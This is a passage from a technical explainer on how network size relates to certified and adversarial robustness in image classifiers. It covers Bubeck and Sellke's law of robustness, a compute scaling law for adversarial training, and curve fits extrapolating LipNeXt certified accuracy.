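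Both accounts can be right because they concern different networks. Loose bounds can make a Lipschitz network underfit no matter how many parameters it has, while LipNeXt's tighter bound may let it get more usable capacity from its parameters.

Whether a network overfits also depends on how hard the task is. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at every radius, even without generated images. The gain shrank from 2.8 points at 36/255 to 0.4 at 108/255, so the network may have been close to the size at which certified accuracy starts to fall. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, certified accuracy did not decline at either radius at two billion parameters.

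### The law of robustness

A theorem gives one reason to expect that robust networks must be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth function needs about n·d parameters to fit n noisy values when each input has d coordinates, whereas about n parameters are usually enough if the function doesn't have to be smooth.

The theorem has three assumptions:

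- The function comes from a family with p parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all inputs.
- The labels contain noise. Its variance, σ², is the part of the labels that the inputs cannot predict.

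Suppose the function's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by an amount γ, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

L ≥ (γ/σ)·√(nd/p).

The proof first bounds the chance that a single function fits n random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so its chance of fitting all n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family of N functions has at most N times that chance, so log N must be at least about nd/L² for some member to be likely to fit. For a family with p parameters, log N is roughly p, so p must be at least about nd if L has to stay constant.

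This requirement is close to the best possible. If the training inputs are well separated, a function with a smooth bump of the right height at each input fits all the labels and has a constant Lipschitz bound. Such a function takes n(d + 1) numbers to store, which are the training inputs and their labels.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is 1.5 × 10⁸. This falls between the sizes of two LipNeXt networks, which have 64 million and 256 million parameters. ImageNet at 224 pixels has 1.28 million images with 150,528 values each, so its n·d is 1.9 × 10¹¹, about 90 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt.

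### Why the required size may be much smaller

The number of pixel values probably overstates d, because neighbouring pixels are similar and natural images may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke show that, under suitable conditions on the surface's curvature, the law holds with the surface's dimension in place of d. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would reduce n·d to 5 × 10⁷, close to LiResNet's 51 million parameters. They also warn that such estimates may not be the right ones to use in the law, because data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.

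Their own estimate, which they call highly speculative, is at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters for a robust ImageNet network. It assumes the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. With the same effective dimension, the law gives about 2 × 10⁹ parameters for the 1.28 million images of the usual benchmark, which is the size of the largest LipNeXt. Depending on the choice of d, the law implies between 50 million and 190 billion parameters for this benchmark.

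The required size also depends on how smooth the function must be. The law assumes inputs scaled to lie within about 1 of each other, but certification radii are tiny compared with the distances between images. If each CIFAR-10 pixel value typically differs from its average by 0.25, an image lies about 14 from the average image. A function that outputs ±1 and certifies radius 36/255 can have a slope of about 7, which becomes 98 when the images are rescaled to a distance of 1. The law then requires only nd/98², or about 16,000 parameters, ignoring constants. This rough calculation suggests that the usual radii are too small for the law to explain why larger networks certify more.

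The law also applies only to networks that fit their training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that this excludes networks that underfit or stop training early enough, and they cite the success of early stopping against robust overfitting as experimental support. Distilling a large teacher into a small student does not avoid the law, because the teacher's size improves the student's bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

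Later work relaxes several of the assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, such as classifiers. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry and allows any ℓp norm. It argues that too much data can make smooth fitting impossible, because points in a bounded region get closer together as their number n grows. The resulting bound on L grows like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so this effect is not a concern unless the effective dimension is very low.

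### A compute law for adversarial training

The law of robustness gives a minimum network size but doesn't describe how accuracy improves as networks grow. To measure that improvement, researchers fit a formula to many training runs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generators of different quality.

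With one of the better generators, the network size N that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation C grew as C^0.56, and the best number of images D grew as C^0.43. With ten times as much computation, the best network is therefore 3.6 times as large and uses 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, because extra images of poor quality help less.

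They also fitted a formula for the loss itself. If the generated images were perfect, it would be

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where the constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this remainder corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the perturbation had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted.

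Their best network reached 74% using just over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰. The remaining 16 points would therefore take 30 doublings of computation, an average of about half a point per doubling. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still present both the 74% and this scaling law as the state of the art for robustness without certificates.

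### Extrapolating certified accuracy

These studies give no comparable formula for certified training. Altstidl and colleagues left scaling laws to future work in 2024. Hu and colleagues describe scaling trends for LipNeXt but do not fit a curve to them. The closest equivalent that Brau and colleagues cite is Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the real training data adds about 5 points. That finding does not cover network size or computation.

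The scaling law for adversarial training does not carry over to certified training. It describes accuracy under attack, which can be high even when certified accuracy is zero, and it assumes that more generated images keep helping. For the Lipschitz networks that Altstidl and colleagues tested, extra images had almost stopped helping by one million generated images.

Several curves fit the results for the five LipNeXt networks with 32 blocks well. The table compares three. One adds a fixed number of points per doubling, another reduces the error rate by a fixed percentage, and the last approaches an arbitrarily chosen ceiling of 40%.

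| Curve | Largest error on the five networks | Prediction at 2 billion parameters | Prediction at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain per doubling | 0.2 points | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| Fixed percentage cut in errors | 0.2 points | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| Ceiling of 40% | 0.4 points | 31.1% | 37.3% |

All three curves fit the measured values to within the variation that Altstidl and colleagues attribute to random seeds. At a trillion parameters, their predictions differ by more than ten points. Training one more network, with two billion parameters, would not show which curve is right, because the predictions at that size differ by only 0.6 points.
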